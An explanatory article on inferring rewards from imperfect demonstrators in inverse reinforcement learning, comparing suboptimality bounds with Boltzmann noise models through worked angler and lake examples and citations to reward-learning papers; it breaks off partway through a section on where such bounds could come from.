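# Inferring rewards from imperfect demonstrators: suboptimality bounds and noise models compared

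## How a reward is inferred from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. The inverse problem is to find the reward given the behaviour. This is useful when people can perform a task more easily than they can score it, and driving is a standard example. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that car makers can collect driving demonstrations at low cost from their own customers.

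The demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour is observed, usually makes mistakes. Anyone inferring a reward from that behaviour therefore has to decide which parts reflect what the demonstrator wants and which parts are mistakes. One way is to assume an upper bound on how much reward the demonstrator loses through its mistakes, and to keep every candidate reward consistent with that bound. Another is to model the mistakes with a probability distribution and pick the reward under which the observed behaviour would have been most likely.

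### The basic definitions

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, an angler is either in a car park or at a lake. In the car park he can wait or walk to the lake, and at the lake he can stay or leave. Every move succeeds. He starts in the car park, γ is 0.8, and he receives a reward of 1 for each period he stays at the lake and 0 otherwise.

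A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The angler's best policy is to walk from the car park to the lake and stay there. A dawdling angler also never leaves the lake, but whenever he is in the car park, he waits with probability 1/4 and walks with probability 3/4.

The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the whole future. The best policy earns 0 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which comes to 4. The dawdler earns 3.75 on average.

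The occupancy measure d is the normalised, discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

The entries of the vector d add up to one. For the best policy, they are 0.2 for walking from the car park and 0.8 for staying at the lake. The expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the sum of r(s,a)d(s,a) over all state-action pairs, written r·d. Return is therefore linear in the reward, and d contains everything about a demonstrator's behaviour that affects the return.

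The suboptimality gap is the best achievable expected return under a given reward minus the demonstrator's return under that reward. The dawdler's gap is 4 − 3.75 = 0.25. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, scale returns by 1 − γ, which makes the gap 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. All gaps below use this scale. The gap depends on the reward, so the same behaviour can be nearly optimal under one candidate reward and far from optimal under another.

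| State and action | Reward | d, best policy | d, dawdler | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park, wait | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Car park, walk | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1875 | 4 |
| Lake, stay | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Lake, leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a demonstrator who makes no mistakes and asked for every reward under which the observed policy is optimal. When the reward depends on the state alone, the answer is a list of linear inequalities, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives in a few lines. An optimal action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The immediate reward R(s) is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so it cancels. What remains is a requirement that the observed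 action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Those values are themselves linear in the reward: V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy. With P_a for the transition probabilities when the agent takes action a everywhere, the conditions are

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

For the angler who walks to the lake and stays, this all reduces to R(lake) ≥ R(car park). Someone who watched him for years would learn only that he likes the lake at least as much as the car park.

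Because the conditions require only that the observed policy do at least as well as the alternatives, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any policy, as does any other constant reward (Parr, 2024, *Learning From Observing Behavior*). Such a reward is called degenerate because it makes every behaviour equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats degeneracy as the key issue throughout and addresses it with a heuristic, which is to choose, among the rewards that satisfy the conditions, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Parr adds a cap on the size of the reward, without which the separation could grow forever, and an optional penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The heuristic is reasonable, but it is the analyst's choice, and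 nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour supports it.

Constant rewards are easy to spot, but potential-based shaping produces rewards that look informative and can differ widely from the original. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Along any path, each discounted Φ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the following step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Since actions can't change this term, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, also proves a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

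The last column of the table shows the rewards when the lake has a potential of 5 and the car park a potential of 0. The angler now earns 4 for the walk, nothing for fishing, and −5 for leaving. These rewards describe a man who enjoys arriving and dreads going home, rather than one who loves fishing. His best policy is unchanged, as are the expected return and suboptimality gap of every policy he could follow. The dawdler still scores 0.1875 × 4 = 0.75.

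This ambiguity is often harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue what different kinds of data can determine about a reward, and observe that ambiguity does no harm when all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in use. Anyone who only needs a good policy for this lake can therefore use either column. But if the path floods, so that walking brings the angler straight back to the car park, an analyst who recorded the shaped reward by state and action, as in the table, would credit him with 4 for every futile attempt. The problem is worse for rewards that may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a learned reward can be practically anything wherever the transition probabilities differ between learning and use.

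More varied observations partly resolve the ambiguity about which reward a demonstrator is pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study demonstrators whose choices include a regular amount of randomness, and resolve the ambiguity by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

### Why behaviour cannot separate a reward from a way of planning

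Imperfect demonstrators add a further ambiguity, which observing them in more environments does not necessarily resolve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a demonstrator as a reward R and a planner p, a function that maps a reward to a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. This holds because a planner can return π regardless of the reward.

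That planner is contrived. A more troubling one is fully intelligent but pursues the opposite of its reward. The planner −p treats a reward the way p treats its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R), and therefore −p(−R) = p(R). For example, an angler who loves the lake and plans perfectly walks there and stays, and so does an angler who hates it and reliably picks whatever he likes least. A rational planner with reward R and an anti-rational planner with reward −R behave identically at every lake.

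Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the second story, absurd as it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Going from one story to the other takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also degenerate. One pairs a planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero, and another pairs a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does. A faithful account of a human being, with each bias measured, would need a longer program than either.

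That last claim is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments and label it a conjecture. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language specifically to make their result fail. The sign reversal needs a much weaker assumption, that a minus sign adds little to a program's length. It is enough to show that behaviour and a preference for simplicity do not determine whether an agent wants an outcome or wants to avoid it.

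People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like, which people could not have learned from observation alone. Inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour requires some assumption of this kind, such as a suboptimality bound or a noise model.

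### A limit on lost return

Suppose someone who knows the demonstrators is willing to declare, for each demonstrator k, a suboptimality bound ε_k: under the true reward, this demonstrator's gap is no larger than ε_k. Writing d_k for the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a candidate reward r survives if

max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k,

where the maximum runs over every occupancy measure that some policy can produce. The feasible reward set contains the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator at once, so it is the intersection of one set per demonstrator. The thought is not new. Armstrong and Mindermann trace the first explicit treatment of suboptimal demonstrators to a method of 2006 that let other policies beat the observed one by some margin and then made the largest such margin small. Kim and colleagues take the margin as given in advance and keep the whole set.

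If the dawdler's bound is 0.1, the original reward passes, with a gap of 0.05. The negated reward, which gives him −1 for each period at the lake, fails. An angler with that reward does best by staying in the car park and scoring 0, but the dawdler scores −0.75, so the gap is 0.75. The bound therefore rules out the anti-rational angler without any account of how the man thinks or why he dawdles.

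A suboptimality bound cannot rule out a constant reward, because under such a reward the gap between optimal and demonstrated performance is always zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and add further constraints and a rule for selecting one reward from the set. Like the heuristic of 2000, these additions do not follow from the bounds. The scale of the reward must also be fixed, since doubling a reward doubles every gap and a bound of 0.1 therefore has no meaning without units. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. The choice of bound matters too. If it is too low, the true reward is excluded, and if it is as high as the largest possible gap, no reward is excluded. Kim and colleagues list the need for known bounds among the limitations of their method, and suggest treating the bounds as tuning parameters when they are unknown.

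### A probability model of errors

The usual noise model is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. In the car park, the angler's expected return is 4 from walking and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from waiting. With β at zero, he is equally likely to do either. With β at 1 he walks 69 per cent of the time, and with β at 5 about 98 per cent. Any mistake is possible, but mistakes that lose more expected return are less likely.

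In a widely used variant, described by Gleave and Toyer, the demonstrator maximises return plus an entropy bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The choice rule keeps its form, but Q now includes the effects of the demonstrator's own future randomness and the resulting bonus. The MaxEnt estimator is based on this version and is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts it for the same reason as earlier work, because many rewards explain the same behaviour.

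Once the rule is in place, maximum likelihood does the inferring. For each candidate reward one computes Q, then the probability of every action the demonstrator took, and one keeps the reward that makes the product of those probabilities largest. In logarithms, the quantity to maximise is the sum, over the observed choices, of

β Q(s,a) − log Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s,a′)).

A reward raises the likelihood through the left-hand term by making the observed actions valuable, but lowers it through the right-hand term if it makes the alternatives valuable as well. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time at the lake and distance walked. In the maximum-entropy version, as Parr's lecture sets out, the slope of the log-likelihood is then the demonstrator's feature totals minus the totals the current reward would produce, and the fitting stops when the two agree. Gleave and Toyer derive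 the same result by choosing the policy with the most entropy among all those that match the demonstrator's feature totals. The reward weights are then the multipliers that enforce the match.

Under the Boltzmann model, a constant reward predicts an even split between walking and waiting because it makes all actions equally valuable. The dawdler's three-to-one ratio of walking to waiting is therefore evidence against it. That ratio means that β times the difference in value equals log 3, about 1.10, so with β known to be 1.37, the difference must be 0.8. We could not infer the size of this difference from a flawless angler, who would show only that walking is better. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the optimal actions, which form a very large family. They also prove that a Boltzmann policy with known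 β determines it up to potential shaping and changes that leave each action's expected immediate reward the same.

That precision depends on the rule being right. Even β has to be set using outside information, because halving it and doubling the reward leaves every probability unchanged. The dawdler also does not follow the rule. The β of 1.37 that reproduces his hesitation in the car park implies that he should leave the lake in about 8 per cent of periods, but he never does. No single β fits both habits under his true reward, so maximum likelihood estimation will adjust the reward to fit them, and a pattern in his errors will be mistaken for a preference. Skalse and colleagues expect this kind of misspecification to be common, since human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann. The error in the inferred reward is largest when a demonstrator keeps making the same mistake,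 because under the Boltzmann rule an action he repeats that often is almost certainly one he values.

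## A choice between two actions, solved both ways

The two approaches already give different answers in a problem with one state and two actions, which is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that anglers at a lake fish each morning from either the jetty or the reeds, and that one morning's choice has no effect on the next. The jetty has a reward of 0.75 and the reeds 0.25. These numbers follow the convention of Kim and colleagues that rewards are non-negative and sum to one, so a single difference determines both of them:

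D = r(jetty) − r(reeds)

The true value of D is 0.5, and candidate values run from −1 to 1. The anglers all want the same fish, so they share this reward, but some choose their spot better than others. An analyst knows how often each angler picks the jetty and wants to infer D. Because there is only one state, the occupancy measure is simply these frequencies, p for the jetty and 1 − p for the reeds, whatever the discount factor.

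### From a bound to an interval

If the jetty is better, a demonstrator loses D on every morning spent in the reeds, so the suboptimality gap is (1 − p)D. If the reeds are better, the loss falls on the mornings at the jetty, and the gap is p|D|. A suboptimality bound ε limits both expressions, which confines D to an interval:

−ε/p ≤ D ≤ ε/(1 − p)

Anna picks the jetty on 90 per cent of mornings. Her true gap is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and someone who knows her declares a bound of 0.1. Her interval for D then runs from −0.1/0.9, about −0.11, to 0.1/0.1 = 1. The bound allows the reeds to be only slightly better, because Anna would then be making a mistake nine mornings out of ten. It does not limit the jetty's advantage, since D could not exceed 1 anyway.

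Ben picks the jetty on only 20 per cent of mornings. His true gap is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is also his declared bound. The upper end of his interval is therefore 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The lower end, −0.4/0.2 = −2, is off the scale, so it excludes nothing. Intersecting his interval with Anna's leaves [−0.11, 0.5].

Although Ben is a poor angler, his choices and the bound on his loss together rule out almost half the range of possible rewards. He spends four mornings out of five in the wrong place, at the reeds, so he would lose a lot if the jetty were much better. If the jetty's advantage were 0.8, for instance, he would lose 0.64. Since he loses at most 0.4, the advantage can be at most 0.5. Without the bound, his choices would suggest that the reeds are better and would give no evidence about the size of the jetty's advantage.

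A good demonstrator can give the same cap, but only if the bound is very accurate. If Anna's bound had equalled her true gap of 0.05, her cap would also have been 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Overstating her gap by 0.05 doubles that cap to 1, whereas overstating Ben's by the same amount raises his cap only to 0.56. An overstatement raises the cap by its own size divided by 1 − p, so a loose bound affects the cap least when the demonstrator usually takes the worse action. Understating a gap is more dangerous, since a bound of 0.3 for Ben would put the cap at 0.375 and exclude the true value.

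### The same data under the Boltzmann model

Both choices lead to the same situation the next morning, so their values differ only by D. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator therefore picks the jetty with probability σ(βD), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the analyst sets the inverse temperature β at 5 for Anna and 1 for Ben, and gives the two demonstrators equal weight. The log-likelihood is

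0.9 log σ(5D) + 0.1 log σ(−5D) + 0.2 log σ(D) + 0.8 log σ(−D).

This function is concave, so it peaks where its slope is zero:

5[0.9 − σ(5D)] + 1[0.2 − σ(D)] = 0

Each bracket contains the observed frequency of choosing the jetty minus the predicted one. The solution is D ≈ 0.31, at which the model predicts the jetty on 82 per cent of Anna's mornings instead of the observed 90, and on 58 per cent of Ben's instead of 20. Ben's error is about five times as large as Anna's, but hers has five times the weight, so the weighted errors cancel. Anna's data alone would have given (log 9)/5, or 0.44, so Ben's choices move the estimate towards the reeds. Under the suboptimality bound, the same choices only limited how far the jetty could be ahead.

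The estimate is too low but has the right sign, so anyone acting on it would fish from the jetty. The model still describes Ben badly. At the true reward, any positive β implies that he picks the jetty more than half the time. He picks it 20 per cent of the time, and matching that would take a β of −2.77.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain why in general terms. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average. The Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy of all distributions with that average shortfall, and each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. β is very large when the shortfall is near zero, zero when the shortfall equals that of random choice, and negative when the shortfall is larger still. At the true reward, random choice falls short by 0.25 on average and Ben by 0.4, so Ben's β is negative.

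### Ten demonstrators who always choose wrongly

Now replace Ben with ten demonstrators who fish from the reeds every morning. Each has a true gap of 0.5. The analyst knows nothing about them, declares a bound of 1, which is the largest gap possible, and sets β at 1. A bound of 1 excludes no value of D, so the interval goes back to Anna's [−0.11, 1]. For the MaxEnt estimator, the slope is zero when

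5[0.9 − σ(5D)] − 10σ(D) = 0,

and the solution is D ≈ −0.42. The estimate now favours the reeds, and anyone acting on it would lose 0.5 every morning. Anna's bound would have excluded this value, because her gap at D = −0.42 would be 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.38, nearly four times what the bound allows.

The sign of the estimate depends on the slope at D = 0, which is the sum of β(p − ½) over the demonstrators. Anna contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2, and each demonstrator who always picks the reeds subtracts 0.5. The estimate is 0.26 with one such demonstrator, zero with four, negative with five, and −1, the end of the scale, with seventeen.

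Kim and colleagues turn this pattern into a general counterexample, using the same one-state problem. One good demonstrator takes the better action with probability 1 − δ and has a bound of δ, for an arbitrarily small δ. Every reward in the feasible set then has D ≥ −δ/(1 − δ), so none rates the better action more than slightly below the worse one. There are also m bad demonstrators, who always take the worse action and have a bound of 1. Before fitting the reward, the analyst fixes two positive inverse temperatures, β_good and β_bad, which may be any function of the declared bounds.

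Choose any number C between 0 and 1. At D = −C, the slope of the log-likelihood is at most

β_good σ(β_good C) − m β_bad σ(−β_bad C).

This is zero or negative as soon as

m ≥ β_good σ(β_good C) / [β_bad σ(−β_bad C)].

Because the log-likelihood is concave, its peak then lies at −C or below. Every MaxEnt estimate therefore assigns a gap of at least C to a demonstrator who always takes the better action. With inverse temperatures of 5 and 1, eighteen bad demonstrators are enough for C = 0.9. Giving the good demonstrator more weight only raises the number needed. The same proposition covers estimators that learn from rankings of demonstrations, using a separate construction with three actions.

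### A positive β for people who are reliably wrong

The algebra of the counterexample is sound, but the β it gives the bad demonstrators is hard to justify. A bound of 1 carries no information, so a demonstrator with that bound may be skilled, random or reliably wrong. But a β of 1 means that the demonstrator takes the better action more often than not. Under the true reward, a demonstrator with that β would pick the reeds on 38 per cent of mornings. All ten would do so on the same morning about once in 17,000 mornings, yet in the example they do it every morning.

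The noise model in this example is misspecified. It is wrong about ten of the eleven demonstrators, while the bounds are all true. If the analyst had set β to zero for those ten, they would have dropped out of the likelihood, leaving Anna's estimate of 0.44. The general construction also fails when β_bad is zero, because the condition on m divides by β_bad. A small positive value also limits the ten demonstrators' effect. With β_bad at 0.1 they lower the estimate only to 0.28, and it turns negative only when β_bad exceeds 0.4.

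The interval's success also depends on knowing that Anna loses at most 0.1. If the analyst had declared a bound of 1 for her as well, the interval would have been [−1, 1]. The counterexample therefore compares a method given a true bound on the best demonstrator with one given a false assumption about all the others.

Analysts make this kind of false statement in practice, often without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the common form of the model has no rationality coefficient, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. If Anna's β were also 1, a single demonstrator who always picked the reeds would lower the estimate to −0.20.

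Experiments also suggest that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful, for several kinds of biased and noisy behaviour as well as for Boltzmann choices. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a slight underestimate appears to be better than an overestimate in gridworlds. Any positive β is an overestimate for the ten demonstrators in the reeds.

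### Fitting β for each demonstrator

Inferring β from the data does not help here if β must be at least zero, although the 2022 work on rationality levels finds that inferring β helps because it avoids overestimating β. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, impose this lower bound of zero in a method that fits a β for each demonstrator along with a shared reward.

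Only the product βD affects the likelihood. If D is positive, a β of (log 9)/D reproduces Anna's 90 per cent exactly and gives her a log-likelihood of −0.33. For someone who always picks the reeds, the best available β is zero, which treats each choice as a coin toss and gives a log-likelihood of −log 2, or −0.69. The total for Anna and the ten others is −7.26.

If D is negative, the model treats Anna's choices as coin tosses, which contribute −0.69 to the log-likelihood. It treats the ten others as excellent anglers. As their β increases, their log-likelihood approaches zero, the highest possible value. The total therefore approaches −0.69, so a negative D fits the choices much better than a positive one.

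In effect, each demonstrator votes for the action they take more often, with a weight of log 2 minus the entropy of their choices. Anna's weight is 0.37, Ben's is 0.19, and a demonstrator who always picks the reeds has a weight of 0.69. One such demonstrator can outvote Anna, whereas it took five when β was fixed at 5 and 1. Fitting β makes the estimate more fragile because, with β restricted to non-negative values, the method cannot distinguish consistency from skill.

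| Demonstrators | Interval from the bounds | MaxEnt estimate, β fixed at 5 for Anna and 1 for others | Estimate with each β fitted, at least zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | [−0.11, 1] | 0.44 | any positive D |
| Anna and Ben | [−0.11, 0.5] | 0.31 | any positive D |
| Anna and one who always picks the reeds | [−0.11, 1] | 0.26 | any negative D |
| Anna and ten who always pick the reeds | [−0.11, 1] | −0.42 | any negative D |

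The last column also shows that we can't determine the size of D if we fit β as well. The choice probabilities depend only on the product βD, so the data from Anna and Ben fit a tiny advantage for the jetty as well as a large one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimating β requires a calibration reward, which is a reward the analyst already knows. Watching the same ten people at a lake where everyone knew the best spot would have shown how badly they choose.

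Beliaev and Pedarsani also let each demonstrator's reward deviate from the shared one, but this does not settle the sign either. The ten could share Anna's reward but deviate in favour of the reeds, or Anna could be the one who deviates. The method penalises large deviations, so here it favours the explanation in which only Anna deviates. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best fit is not unique and that they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward.

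Allowing β to be negative removes the bias towards the reeds, but two explanations then tie, each with a log-likelihood of −0.33. In one, D is positive and a large negative β accounts for the ten. In the other, D is negative and a negative β accounts for Anna. These are again the rational and anti-rational planners of Armstrong and Mindermann.

The same tie arises in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The method fits a shared reward and a trust value for each annotator, which plays the role of β and may be negative. It starts from a reward of zero and equal trust, so the majority of annotators determines the direction of the first step, and later steps reinforce it. In simulations, the method recovered the correct sign in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and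 one adversarial one, but never with one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones. At the lake, where ten of the eleven demonstrators are wrong, following the majority would mean choosing the reeds.

Outside knowledge about one person is enough to break the tie. Suppose the analyst requires Anna's β to be non-negative and leaves the others free. A positive D still has a log-likelihood of −0.33, but a negative D drops to −0.69 because the model must now treat Anna's choices as coin tosses. A positive D therefore fits better, however many people sit in the reeds. The noise model can get the direction right from much the same kind of knowledge that the bounds use, which is that Anna is reasonably good.

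### Choosing a value from the interval

The interval [−0.11, 1] contains the true value, but it also contains zero, where the two spots would be equally good. Zero corresponds to a constant reward, which no suboptimality bound can exclude, so no set of these bounds can show that either action is strictly better. With Anna and Ben as demonstrators, the MaxEnt estimator picks the right spot, but the interval doesn't determine which spot is better.

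An analyst who has to act can still compare the worst cases. Given the interval from Anna and Ben, fishing from the jetty loses at most 0.11, while fishing from the reeds could lose 0.5. A cautious analyst would choose the jetty, but caution is a decision rule and does not follow from the bounds.

Kim and colleagues instead propose picking the reward in the feasible set that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a baseline policy. The baseline should be substantially worse than the demonstrators, and where no natural one exists, they suggest a policy that chooses at random. At the lake, this means maximising (p̄ − 0.5)D, where p̄ is the average frequency of choosing the jetty. For Anna and Ben, p̄ is 0.55, so the maximum is at the largest D in the interval, 0.5. This equals the true value only because Ben's bound happens to equal his true gap.

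For Anna and the ten others, p̄ is 0.08, and the rule picks the smallest D, −0.11. That is closer to the true value than the MaxEnt estimator's −0.42, but anyone who acts on either number still fishes from the reeds. The random baseline violates the rule's requirement here because it loses less than the average demonstrator (0.25 versus 0.46). Always fishing from the reeds would narrowly meet the requirement, and using it as the baseline would make the rule pick D = 1. But to choose that baseline, the analyst would already have to know that the reeds are the worse spot.

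Kim and colleagues also describe two kinds of extra constraint. One discourages rewards that make untried actions look attractive, and it has no effect here because the demonstrators have together tried both spots. The other uses knowledge of how much better one demonstrator is than another. If the analyst knows that Anna outperforms each of the ten by at least 0.2, then 0.9D ≥ 0.2, so D is at least 0.22 and the jetty is better. Knowing only that Anna does at least as well as they do gives D ≥ 0, so the constant reward remains in the set.

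## One optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones

In the lake example, the bounds for Anna and Ben left open whether the jetty was at least as good as the reeds. Suppose a third angler fishes from the jetty every morning and the analyst knows that he is optimal. Then the jetty must be at least as good as the reeds, so D cannot be negative, and together with Ben's bound the interval becomes [0, 0.5].

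Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this combination in general. Their motivating example is a racing company that employs professionals, test drivers and trainees, and wants the reward that explains how the professionals drive. They assume one demonstrator is optimal and each of the others falls short by no more than a known amount. They work out how much the weaker demonstrators narrow down the possible rewards, and how much data this takes.

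### All the rewards that fit a perfect demonstrator

The analysis starts with the feasible reward set for the optimal demonstrator alone. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit formula for every reward in that set.

Let V(s) be the demonstrator's expected return from state s, and Q(s,a) its return if it takes action a once and then goes back to its usual policy. The demonstrator is optimal when Q(s,a) equals V(s) for every action it takes and is no larger than V(s) for every action it avoids. Call the difference V(s) − Q(s,a) the penalty, ζ(s,a). It is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the others. Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

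r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − ζ(s,a),

where p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The formula also works in the other direction. Any V, combined with any non-negative penalties on the avoided actions, produces a reward under which the demonstrator is optimal.

The terms in V are potential-based shaping, with −V as the potential. For the angler who walks to the lake and stays, V is 4 in the car park and 5 at the lake. The penalty is 4 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.8 for waiting in the car park and 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 for leaving the lake. The shaped reward that made him seem to enjoy arriving and dread going home gives different values of V but the same two penalties. The penalties therefore determine which actions are better and by how much. If they are all zero, the reward is degenerate.

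Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal demonstrator takes an action with positive probability only if that action is optimal. How often it takes the action therefore adds no information beyond whether it ever does. This makes the assumption of optimality fragile. If an analyst mistakenly assumed that Anna was optimal, her going to the reeds one morning in ten would mean that the reeds are exactly as good as the jetty. D would then have to be zero, leaving only the constant reward.

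### How a weaker demonstrator limits the penalties

Poiani and colleagues require each weaker demonstrator i to have an expected return within ξ_i of the optimum from every starting state. This is stricter than the bound ε_k, which applies to the average over starting states. They also leave returns unscaled, so the dawdling angler's gap is 0.25 here instead of 0.05. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and no penalty can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

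To see what the bound implies, insert the formula for r into the weaker demonstrator's return. The shaping terms cancel along its path, leaving V(s′) for the starting state s′, minus the penalties it incurs on the way. Its gap is therefore the expected discounted sum of those penalties, and the bound becomes

Σ_s n_i(s′,s) Σ_a π_i(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ_i for every starting state s′.

Here π_i(a|s) is the probability that demonstrator i takes action a in state s, and n_i(s′,s) is the expected discounted number of times it visits s after starting in s′. These constraints are linear in ζ, so a computer can quickly check whether a given set of penalties satisfies them.

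The dawdler waits in the car park with probability 1/4. Starting there, he makes 1/(1 − 0.8 × 1/4) = 1.25 discounted visits to the car park, so his gap is 1.25 × 1/4 × ζ(wait), or 0.3125 ζ(wait). With the true penalty of 0.8, this equals his actual gap of 0.25. If the analyst declares a bound of exactly 0.25 for him, the penalty for waiting can be at most 0.8. A bound of 0.5 would allow a penalty of up to 1.6, which excludes nothing, because with rewards between 0 and 1 the penalty for waiting in this car park can't exceed 1.

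A weaker demonstrator limits the penalty for an action only if it takes that action and the optimal demonstrator avoids it. If the weaker demonstrator never takes the action, π_i(a|s) is zero and the penalty drops out of the sum. The dawdler, for example, never leaves the lake, so he provides no information about the penalty for leaving, whatever his bound. If the optimal demonstrator takes the action too, the penalty is already zero, so a trainee who drives exactly like the professional adds nothing. But if a trainee brakes later than the professional and loses little, this shows that the penalty for late braking is not very large.

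Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, the optimal demonstrator takes action A1 and the weaker one takes A2. Both then move to the second state and behave identically there. The optimal demonstrator's choice implies r(A1) ≥ r(A2), which leaves half of the square of possible reward pairs. The weaker demonstrator's bound adds the constraint r(A1) − r(A2) ≤ ξ. A bound of 0.5 removes a quarter of that half, and a bound of 0.1 removes about four fifths of it. As in the lake example, the pairs with r(A1) = r(A2) always remain.

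In larger problems, each penalty in the sum must satisfy the bound on its own, which gives a simple limit:

ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ_i / (n_i(s′,s) π_i(a|s)).

The analyst can use whichever starting state and demonstrator make this limit smallest. The table shows the limit for a discount factor of 0.9 and a bound of 1. With these values, penalties can never exceed 10.

| How the weaker demonstrator behaves | Discounted visits to the state | Probability of the action | Limit on the penalty |
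|---|---|---|---|
| Visits once, always takes the action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits once, takes the action half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Visits once, takes the action a tenth of the time | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Stays there, takes the action every period | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A demonstrator who takes the action only a tenth of the time rules out no reward functions, because an action that loses a lot of reward each time can still lose little on average if it is rare enough. The most informative demonstrators consistently choose differently from the optimal one and still lose little reward.

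The limit can fall by much more than the feasible set shrinks. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty can reach 10 only if the action forfeits all future reward. In the two-state example, both actions lead to the same place, so the penalty is the difference between two rewards and can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.5 therefore lowers the limit twentyfold, from 10 to 0.5, but excludes only a quarter of the rewards. The same caution applies when Poiani and colleagues measure the reduction by the volume of the possible penalties, because they calculate only upper limits on the two volumes.

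### Where the bounds could come from

Poiani and colleagues describe three situations in which an analyst could calculate ξ without knowing the reward. In the first, the weaker demonstrator is optimal for the same reward but has mistaken beliefs about the transition probabilities. The bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error, where the error for a state-action pair is the sum of the absolute differences in its transition probabilities. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the multiplier is 180. If the demonstrator believes that a fair coin lands heads 53 per cent of the time, the error is 0.06 and the bound is 10.8, which excludes nothing.

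In the second situation, the weaker demonstrator plans with a different discount factor γ′, and the bound is 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). When γ is 0.9, the bound is 6.7 for a demonstrator who uses 0.85 and 10 for one who uses 0.8. An analyst who knows γ′ could instead require the demonstrator to be optimal under γ′, which would exclude every reward that the bound excludes and possibly more.

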